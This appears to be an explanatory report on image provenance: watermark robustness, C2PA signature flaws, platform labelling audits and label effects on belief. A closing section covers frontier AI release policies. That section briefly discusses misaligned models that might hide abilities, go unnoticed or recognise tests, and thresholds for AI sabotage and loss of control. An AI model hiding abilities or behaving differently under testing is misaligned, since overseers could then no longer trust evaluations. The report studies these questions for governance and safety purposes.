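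Two studies with measurements reached very different results. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) tested eight watermarks against five editors, with detectors set to flag about 1 per cent of unmarked images. After one edit, the detectors found seven of the watermarks in 98.6 to 100 per cent of images, but found the eighth, Tree-Ring, in only 63 to 80 per cent. Compressing, blurring or otherwise distorting the edited images reduced detection to between 36 and 47 per cent for Tree-Ring and between 80 and 97 per cent for three others, while detection of the remaining four stayed above 99 per cent. In a separate test, Tree-Ring was detectable in only 6 per cent of images after five edits in a row.

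In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three other watermarks at the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate. After ordinary edits with a recent editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, the watermarks were detected in only 16 to 75 per cent of images. One of the three survived in 99.9 per cent of church pictures edited with an older program, but in only 33.9 per cent of those edited with Kontext. Retraining the detector on as many as 3,200 edited images did not recover the lost marks, which suggests that the editor had destroyed the information.

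The two studies used different watermarks and different editors, so comparing them doesn't show which difference explains the gap. A watermark's survival rate with one editor may not predict its survival rate with another. Neither the two studies nor the October benchmark tested SynthID, the watermark that Google and OpenAI use for images.

Wu and colleagues also tried changing the editor instead of the watermark, by retraining Kontext to preserve marks already in a picture. Detection rose to between 97.8 and 100 per cent, and the results stayed close to the original edits. This could prevent many accidental losses if companies that run editing services adopted it, but someone who wants to remove the mark could still use another editor.

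### Marks removed on purpose

In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report for Microsoft, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that sophisticated attackers can remove even the most robust invisible watermarks. They expect the most capable attackers, such as those working for governments, to be able to undermine signed records, watermarks and fingerprints. These conclusions are more persuasive because Microsoft helped found C2PA and has a reason to present provenance favourably.

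Young and colleagues cite the winning entry in a 2024 competition, which removed invisible image watermarks almost perfectly with little visible damage. They also cite similar results for audio and say that every text watermark is vulnerable to paraphrasing. Lee and Cho cite a 2024 proof by Zhao and colleagues that regenerating a picture with AI can remove any watermark that changes the picture by only a limited amount. The proof leaves open whether marks built into the generation process are harder to remove.

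Visible marks are much easier to remove. In October 2025, tools that strip the visible watermark from videos made with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, spread across the web, and using them takes no skill.

The newspaper editor needs a public detector to check the bridge picture, but an attacker can use the same detector to check whether they have removed the mark. Young and colleagues recommend extra protection, such as using several watermarks, before a company opens its detector to the public. They also criticise laws that require more than the technology can deliver. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible.

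### Forged and altered records

Provenance records can also be forged, which gives an image a false history. A photographer known as Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could put a genuine Nikon signature on an AI-generated image. Nikon paused its image authenticity service and said it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

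Revoking a certificate protects people only if their verification software checks for revocations. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) ran Horshack's image through two checkers months after Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Adobe's checker reported the signature as valid and the other reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

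The test was part of what the researchers call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. The team, which included a researcher from the US National Security Agency, examined the specifications, several checkers and the conformance programme, and built a formal model of the core protocols. It judged the system against five goals. The specifications claim only two of these:

- A checker can detect tampering with the signed record.
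- A checker can detect changes to the protected parts of the file.

The researchers added three that they consider essential:

- The signer and the checker agree on the time of signing.
- Different checkers give the same verdict on the same file.
- A checker can detect a change to any part of the file.

Golaszewski and colleagues concluded that C2PA meets none of the five. The missing revocation checks alone defeat all five, because an attacker with a stolen or misused key can sign anything. C2PA made these checks optional to protect privacy, since an online check can reveal to a certificate authority what someone is viewing. They reply that a downloadable list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the standard forbids it.

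Other flaws can be exploited without a stolen key. The signed data does not refer to the trusted time stamp, so the researchers could replace the time stamp without detection, and checkers displayed the altered date. An old picture of a bridge collapse could appear new. Google's Pixel 10 Pro kept a photograph's location outside the protected part of the file. The researchers changed the location, and a checker from the conformance programme displayed the false one.

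Genuine provenance records can also fail verification. An unaltered image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed its check in January 2025 but failed a year later, partly because certificates had expired. Some US election records must be kept for 22 months, which is longer than this image remained verifiable.

The verdict that C2PA fails all five goals is harsher than some of the evidence supports. Three of the goals are the researchers' own, and they found no weakness in the underlying cryptography, only in how the standard uses it. C2PA deliberately allows parts of a file to be unprotected so that people can delete private details, but someone who sees a date and a place beside a valid signature will naturally assume the signature covers both. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

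Where the signing happens also matters. Young and colleagues think a record signed in a well-protected data centre can be highly reliable, but that one signed by an ordinary offline camera is less so unless the camera has secure hardware. By that reasoning, the chatbot company's signature on the bridge picture deserves more trust than a typical camera's signature on a photograph of a real bridge.

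Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the standard (January 2026) and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 (April 2026) addressed none of their concerns. With version 2.3, the conformance programme also began assigning security levels to signing certificates, so that a checker can tell well-protected signers from poorly protected ones. These levels do not help if the checker ignores revocations. The researchers add that the programme sets no security requirements for checkers and relies largely on what companies report about their own products.

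C2PA's news page listed no response to the analysis by the end of July 2026, though the coalition may have replied elsewhere. Its Security Considerations document describes threats and countermeasures but does not assess how likely the threats are.

### When two marks disagree

A picture's signed record and watermark can contradict each other even when neither is forged. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, watermarked 500 AI-generated images as AI-made, then gave them signed records that mentioned only an edit in a photo program. When checked separately, the signatures were valid and the watermarks were detectable. The records left out the images' AI origin, which the C2PA specification does not require signers to state.

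The researchers signed the records with a certificate they had made themselves, so a checker that used C2PA's Trust List should have marked the records "valid" but not "trusted". A more convincing deception would need a signer on the list.

Checking both marks together exposes the problem. Nemecek and colleagues wrote a program that looks for an AI watermark in any file whose valid record does not mention AI. It correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or degraded as a screenshot might. However, all the images came from one generator and carried one watermark that the researchers could read, and nobody tried to remove it. A public checker would need access to many companies' detectors.

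A contradiction between provenance marks also does not show which one is misleading. Suppose a photographer uses an AI tool to erase a speck of dust from a genuine photograph, and the tool adds its watermark. A checker that reads only the watermark might call the whole picture AI-generated. Young and colleagues warn that someone could do this deliberately to discredit a real photograph, which they call a "reversal" attack. The attacker would not need to forge anything, because the tool adds the watermark itself. A checker could reveal the attack by showing the original picture and the small area that the tool changed.

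To avoid such mistakes, Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from the three kinds of mark. They found that high confidence is justified only when the file has a valid record whose hash matches the file, or when a watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches it. They suggest that public checkers consider showing only results that meet one of these conditions.

This rule would protect people from weak evidence that looks strong, but it has a considerable drawback. A screenshot never matches the original hash, so a member of the public who checked a screenshot of the bridge picture would get no answer even if the watermark was intact. Young and colleagues would still let investigators see the weaker signals, and journalists might qualify, since they can weigh a watermark against other evidence.

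### What a detector's answer means

Even when a detector works as intended, its results are easy to misread. Suppose a social network hosts a million images, of which 100,000 are AI-made, and half of those carry a watermark. The detector finds 90 per cent of the watermarks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of unmarked images.

The detector will find 45,000 of the 50,000 marked images. It will also wrongly report a mark in 950 of the 950,000 unmarked ones, about 50 of which will be AI-made. Of the 45,950 flagged images, 45,050 (98 per cent) are AI-made, so a flag is strong evidence that AI made the image.

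Of the other 954,050 images, 54,950 are AI-made, or 5.8 per cent, so someone who reads "no watermark found" as "real photograph" will be wrong about one time in 17. Before the check, the chance that a random image was AI-made was 10 per cent, so the absence of a flag reduces that chance by less than half.

The figures change if AI companies mark a larger or smaller share of their output:

| Share of AI-made images with a mark | Images flagged | Chance that a flagged image is AI-made | Chance that an unflagged image is AI-made |
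|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90,900 | 99.0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 45,950 | 98.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 9,990 | 91.0% | 9.2% |
| 1% | 1,899 | 52.6% | 9.9% |

When only a small share of images carry marks, the absence of a flag means almost nothing. As that share falls further, the flags become unreliable too, because the number of false alarms stays at about a thousand while the number of correct flags falls. It is hard to say which part of the table matches current conditions. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38 per cent of AI image generators had adequate watermarking, but that is a share of generators rather than images, and one popular generator may produce more images than dozens of small ones.

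Losing marks has a similar effect to never adding them. If editing cut the detection rate in the original example from 90 to 34 per cent, a flagged image would still have a 95 per cent chance of being AI-made. The chance that an unflagged image was AI-made would rise from 5.8 to 8.4 per cent.

False alarms reduce the reliability of the flags more. The example's rate of 0.1 per cent is hard to achieve, and some real detectors have far higher rates. In the October benchmark, TrustMark's own detectors wrongly reported a mark in 2.1 to 4.4 per cent of checks, depending on the version. In the example, only 71 per cent of flagged images would be AI-made at the lower rate, and 54 per cent at the higher. The detectors produced no false alarms when Kazempourradi and colleagues had them look for one expected message instead of any valid one, but 85 unmarked images are too few to confirm a rate as low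 as 0.1 per cent. The team calculated that this would take 3,688 images with no false alarms.

### Ordinary and determined users

Defenders of provenance can argue that marks are worth adding even if a skilled attacker will remove them. Most people who ask a chatbot for a picture, such as one for a birthday card, have no reason to hide where it came from, so the mark only has to survive ordinary handling. Young and colleagues similarly argue that combining marks can help against hobbyists and other unsophisticated opponents.

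The survival rates support part of this argument. The better watermarks withstand compression well, though some of them do poorly against AI editing. The argument also assumes that few people will bother to remove a mark, which none of these studies measured. The rush of removal tools for Sora 2 suggests that many people will remove a mark if it takes one click. The line between ordinary and determined users therefore depends partly on how easy the tools are to find.

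Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, propose using watermarks to measure how much AI-made content is circulating. They agree with critics that watermarks cannot reliably settle where a single item came from. They compare their proposal to testing a town's wastewater for a disease instead of testing each resident. A music service, for example, could track the share of AI-made songs in its catalogue without deciding whether any particular musician had cheated.

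The social network in the example could do the same. It has 45,950 flags and knows its detector's error rates, so it can work out how many images carry marks:

(45,950 − 0.001 × 1,000,000) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 50,000.

To get from there to the 100,000 that are AI-made, the network would also have to know that half of the AI-made pictures are marked. If another large generator started marking its pictures next month, the count would jump even if people posted no more AI images than before. The network could avoid this problem by tracking one company that marks everything it makes, but it would then learn only about that company's pictures. The detection rate would also have to stay constant, and a popular new image editor could change it.

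Neither use helps much with deliberate deception. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 AI-made images are meant to deceive, and everyone who made them either removed the mark or chose a generator that does not add one. The detector would still be correct for about 98 per cent of the images it flagged, but it would flag only about one of those 1,000, by wrongly detecting a mark. Researchers could check how realistic this is by collecting images that other evidence has exposed as AI-made deceptions and counting how many still carry a mark.

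## Do provenance marks reach viewers, and do labels change what they believe?

Most people who see the picture of the collapsed bridge will see it in a social media feed and never run a detector on it. The mark can help them only if the platform reads it at upload and shows a label such as "AI-generated".

### From upload to label

In October 2025, journalists posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. The file carried a signed record identifying OpenAI as its source. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), every platform removed the record, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real. YouTube labeled it "Altered or synthetic content", without mentioning AI, and viewers had to open the video's description to see the label. Google, which owns YouTube, said adoption would take time.

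That same month, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported a larger test of how often platforms add labels. It posted 516 AI images and videos across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling was still a work in progress. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the signed records but sometimes use them only internally. A platform may therefore have a record that AI made the bridge picture and not tell its users.

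When Indicator repeated its test in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, every platform except Instagram had improved its labelling. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Meta's image generator did not seem to be attaching signed records for other platforms to read.

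In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested 17 files from ten AI tools on four platforms (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61 per cent).

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
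| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The difference for Instagram is too large to be due to chance, but some of it may be because the two audits covered different mixes of AI tools.

Platforms did not always label files that carried a mark. Fifteen of the 17 files had a machine-readable signal. All four platforms labelled every file from Google's Gemini, but TikTok labelled neither file from OpenAI, which attaches the kind of signed record that TikTok says it uses.

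Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their own posts where they could. Most of the original signals were gone. The exceptions were those that Google's and OpenAI's checkers could read, which were presumably watermarks. A picture saved from one platform and posted on another may therefore arrive without its signed record. Only TikTok consistently added its own record when it labelled a post.

### Labels on real posts

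Test uploads are an easy case, because the researchers leave the marks in place. Rijsbosch and colleagues studied other people's posts, collecting 10,722 by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", along with some AI terms. They checked a random 500 by hand for deepfakes, which they defined as realistic generated or altered content that could pass as genuine.

Of the 400 posts found using words about public affairs, 43 were deepfakes, and 14 of those (33 per cent) had a platform's AI label. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between about 20 and 47 per cent. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as a deepfake only if they saw clear signs of fakery, so they probably missed some of the most convincing ones. Five posts in which they found no clear signs carried an AI label.

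A labelled post may not show its label in the feed. About 40 per cent of labels on Instagram and 18 per cent of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description.

Platforms can also label posts that carry no mark. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026, and creators can remove labels it adds, though not those based on more reliable signals. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when the platform wrongly labels human-made work as AI-generated.

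### Do people notice the label?

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, held discussions with 18 people in Europe and the United States. Many had not noticed AI labels, even on platforms that already used them.

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that users viewed labels on more than 360 million Facebook items over 29 days in October 2024. Users acted on the label, presumably by tapping it, on fewer than 6 million items. These are counts of items, so they do not show what share of people read a label and scrolled on.

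In experiments, by contrast, nearly everyone notices the label. In one described below, 97.8 per cent of participants shown an AI label could recall it afterwards. The experiments therefore measure a label's effect on people who have noticed it, and its average effect in a busy feed is probably smaller.

### Do they believe the content?

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans real posts with misleading AI images. Each person saw one post, with or without a label, and later rated how much they believed its claim. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that would move an average viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th.

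Stronger wording tended to have a larger effect. The label "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "False" by 0.23, although the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

All of those posts were misleading, so any drop in belief was an improvement. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also tested true claims. They showed 1,354 people 24 posts, split evenly between true and false claims and between AI and human-made images. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

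Participants recognised false claims illustrated with AI images 84.9 per cent of the time when the image was labelled and 82.1 per cent of the time when it was not. But labels also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images.

Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.47 without labels, on a scale where zero means guessing (p = 0.046). That result depends on the mix of posts, and the same labels would help more often than they hurt in a feed where most AI images accompany false claims.

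### Why "AI-made" lowers belief in true content

Readers also trust true headlines less when they carry an AI label. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 4,976 people in the US and the UK. In the first, an AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. Labelling false headlines "false" lowered the ratings by 9.33 points.

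The second experiment tested why the label had this effect by giving some readers a definition of "AI-generated". The label made readers more sceptical if they got no definition or were told that AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article, but not if they were told that AI only polished the text or wrote a first draft. Readers apparently assume that "AI-generated" means nobody supervised the work.

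These participants came from an online panel of volunteers, who may differ from the public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults and also found that a label made an article seem less accurate. The label had limited effects beyond that.

"AI-made" describes how a picture was produced, while "misleading" is a judgement about what it leads people to believe. A picture can deserve one label without the other, as with an artist's openly AI-made illustration or a real photograph with a false caption. A platform can add an "AI-made" label automatically from a provenance mark, but someone has to check the facts before it can add a "misleading" label. Altay and Gilardi recommend that platforms label false AI content as false, because calling it AI-generated has a much weaker effect.

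### The effect on content without a label

Labelling some posts may also make unlabelled posts seem more trustworthy. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people who saw labels on AI images were more likely than people who saw no labels to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. They may have assumed that the platform had checked the unlabelled posts and found nothing wrong. Fact-checking researchers call this the implied truth effect.

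The evidence for this effect is mixed. Altay and Gilardi did not find it for headlines, and the instructions in the image study may have contributed to it. The researchers told the labelled groups that the platform had a labelling system, but warned the comparison group that posts might contain AI images, which could have made that group more suspicious from the start.

Even a small effect of this kind could matter when a platform misses most AI images. Suppose a platform labels a third of the false posts that use AI images and displays 60 per cent of those labels in the feed. Viewers would then see a label on one in five of these posts. If each visible label reduces the share of viewers who are fooled from 17.9 to 15.1 per cent, the number fooled over 1,000 views would fall from 179 to about 173. That gain would disappear if the lack of a label raised the share fooled in the other 800 views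 by 0.7 percentage points.

About 76 per cent of people who saw labels in the image study nevertheless said they would like them on real platforms. They did not fully trust the labels, though, and in the group where every label was correct, 67 per cent thought they had seen AI images without one.

### Do they share it?

The label "AI-Generated" hardly changed people's willingness to share misleading images in either experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues. The estimated reductions were 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, both small enough to be due to chance. In the first experiment, the labels "Manipulated" and "False" did reduce willingness to share. People may share a picture because it is funny or striking, so learning that AI made it may not stop them.

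All these experiments asked people what they would do. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which engagement fell when content had an AI label. If that is common, creators who depend on an audience have a reason to leave the label off.

### Does it still persuade them?

Labeling a written argument as AI-generated seems to make almost no difference to how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written case for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the text, told others that a human expert did, and gave the rest no author.

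The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so a reduction of more than about two points is unlikely. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it, although nearly everyone believed the label.

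*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots. Talking to one raised participants' support for a policy by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with one, even though 97.8 per cent recalled the label. Telling them that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its influence.

A reader can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, which may explain why the label matters so little here. But a photograph or video is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded that event, so someone who knows that a video is fake should ignore it when deciding what happened.

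Deepfake videos still influence many people despite transparency warnings. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. The first two used a video of a fictional official confessing to taking a bribe. Some participants saw a deepfake, a control group saw a version in which noise hid the confession, and, in the second experiment only, others saw a real recording of an actor.

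Before the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was one. Everyone then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). In the second experiment, the control group averaged −0.29.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
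| Real recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed about 63 per cent of the deepfake's effect, measured against the control group, though each group had only 34 to 48 people. Across the three experiments, between 45 and 54 per cent of participants who were warned and accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty.

The fictional setting may explain part of this. Participants knew almost nothing else about the official, and some may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule this out.

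The general warning made people doubt the real recording without making them more likely to call the deepfake fake. An earlier experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, found a similar problem. After a warning that at least one of five videos was a deepfake, just 21.6 per cent of participants picked out only the fake, while nearly half suspected more than one video. A label on a particular item is therefore safer than a general warning about AI.

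### Fraud, abuse and correction

These audits and experiments counted labels or measured people's stated beliefs and intentions shortly after they saw a post. None measured whether provenance reduces fraud or abuse, or speeds up the correction of false stories.

Labels could do little against some harms. If a criminal clones a woman's voice and phones her father to ask for money, he sees no label. If a pupil circulates a fake nude picture of a classmate, she is still humiliated even if the other pupils see and believe a label saying it is fake. A watermark that identifies the AI tool's customer might help investigators find who made the picture, but that benefit would need to be tested separately.

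Quicker correction is more plausible, since a readable mark could save the newspaper editor hours of work on the bridge picture. Researchers could test this by giving some newsrooms a provenance checker, then comparing how long newsrooms with and without it take to identify the same false pictures and how many real ones they wrongly reject.

Existing platform records are of little help. Rijsbosch and colleagues checked their deepfakes again after two to four weeks, and four had disappeared, two with labels and two without, which is too few to compare. The EU keeps a public database of platforms' moderation decisions, but users cannot filter it for decisions to label a post.

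## How are test results and provenance meant to enter the release decision?

A test result can stop a release only if someone has decided beforehand which results are bad enough. The largest developers have written such rules for a few extreme dangers. They test new models against a capability threshold, which describes something a model must not be able to do without extra protection. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must add safeguards, and someone must decide whether they are good enough.

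Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model crosses the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give people with basic relevant training meaningfully more help in making a known weapon of either kind than the tools available in 2021 did. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold.

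The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. If the model has crossed it, the group reviews a second report on the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. The company's leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

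METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies of this kind.

### Three companies' rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) take the same general approach as OpenAI, but differ in who decides and how firmly a bad result binds the company.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
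|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, loss of human control |
| What a crossed threshold requires | Planned protections and a published account of the risk | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development at "Critical" | A finding that the remaining risk is acceptable |
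| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Allowance for rivals | Can justify going ahead by comparison with other developers' risks, if the board and a trust approve | Can lower safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones | Can count rivals' weaker safeguards when judging how much risk its own model adds |

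The companies set different thresholds even for the same danger. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement includes making a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of progress, if automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to the numerical part of Anthropic's threshold but far from OpenAI's.

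Anthropic revised the wording of this threshold in April and July 2026. Under the July version, steady progress does not count as crossing it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic said the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been difficult to define. That may well be true, but a threshold restrains a company less if the company can redefine it as its models get close to it. The board must approve each change, and Anthropic publishes the changes.

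The tests are less settled than the thresholds. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that promise with plans the company expects to carry out whatever other developers do, and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

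Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

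The argument about rivals has some merit, because a dangerous model from another company would exist whatever Anthropic did. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and protections could then weaken step by step across the industry. OpenAI's exception guards against this better than Google's. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's release, publicly admit that it is lowering its safeguards, keep them stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google treats rivals' safeguards as one consideration among several.

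All three companies leave the decision to insiders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, learn of it afterwards. The board and the Trust must approve a decision only when the comparison with rivals plays a major part in it. Google does not identify its "appropriate governance function", so an outsider cannot tell whether the people deciding are also responsible for meeting a launch date. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the governance section "thin".

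The rules also apply at different times. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, with a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for releases outside the company. OpenAI's "Critical" level also applies during development. Its 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

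That provision had become relevant by August 2026, when *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its Astra model had come close to the "Critical" cyber threshold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to meet the threshold.

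### Safety cases

Google also requires a safety case when a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels. A safety case is an argument that a particular use of a system is acceptably safe. Its main claim breaks down into smaller claims, each supported by evidence, so readers can see which part of the argument would fail if a test result turned out to be wrong.

A company might claim that releasing its chatbot will not make a chemical attack significantly more likely. It could argue that the model is not capable enough in chemistry to help, that its safeguards would stop an attacker, or that only trustworthy people will have access. If the model answers 80 of 100 dangerous chemistry questions correctly with its safeguards off, the company can no longer use the first argument. It can't use the third either if the chatbot is public, so it has to show that the safeguards work,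 with evidence from people who have seriously tried to break them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains an argument much like a safety case. Its analysis of misaligned models has eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's protections would probably prevent several other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

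The claim about unnoticed misalignment rests on four others, including claims about experience with earlier models and the results of the company's alignment tests. Anthropic describes two of the four conclusions as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely", yet judges the overall possibility "very unlikely". Combining the evidence like this is reasonable if the pieces are independent. Two independent findings that each cut the odds of a danger by a factor of five together cut them by a factor of 25. If both findings assume that the model did not recognise the tests, the combined effect could be much smaller. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

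### How much evidence is enough?

A threshold or a safety case does not by itself settle how strong the evidence must be. Kaur derives a rule from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model costs L times as much as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing has the lower expected cost when

(probability that the model is unsafe) × L ≤ (probability that it is acceptable).

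The odds that the model is unsafe must therefore be no higher than 1 to L. If the odds before the test were O, a clean result must reduce them by a factor of at least L × O.

For example, a regulator might consider a wrong release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and start with even odds, so that L is 100 and O is 1. The clean result must then make the odds 100 times smaller. If the regulator is trying to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent, each clean prompt shrinks the odds by a factor of about 1.0005, so the test needs 9,204 clean prompts. It would need 915 if both rates were ten times higher and 92,097 if both were ten times lower.

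The number of prompts needed depends much more on the harm rate than on how much worse a wrong release is than a delay. If a wrong release were 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the regulator would need about 13,800 clean prompts instead of 9,204. If the regulator initially put the chance that the model was unsafe at 10 per cent, it would need about 4,800.

Requiring a test with no harmful answers would also reject nearly every acceptable model. A chatbot with the lower harm rate, 0.05 per cent, should give between four and five harmful answers in 9,204 prompts, and has a 1 per cent chance of giving none. A larger test that allows some failures would be more practical. With 40,000 independent prompts and a perfect scorer, a result of up to 22 harmful answers would still shrink the odds a hundredfold, and a chatbot with the lower rate would pass about 72 per cent of the time.

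The choice of L and O matters most when a company is already confident. If it puts the odds that its model is unsafe at 1 to 200, then L × O is 0.5 and the rule permits release without a test. The company also bears the losses from a delay, while much of the harm from a wrong release may fall on other people. Someone who does not gain from the launch should therefore set both numbers.

### What the law requires of testing

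Governments have mostly required developers to write and follow safety rules, and have let the companies set the thresholds. GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The state does not approve models, so a company can legally release a model that did badly on a test if it discloses the results and follows its own framework.

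The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's own framework is concerned with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet the new legal requirements. The document says that the company's older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and, unlike the law, does not depend on the amount of computing power used.

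The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, ties test results more closely to release. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter agree to define in advance when a risk is acceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if they judge that it meets that standard. They must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time they put it on the market. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless an exception applies.

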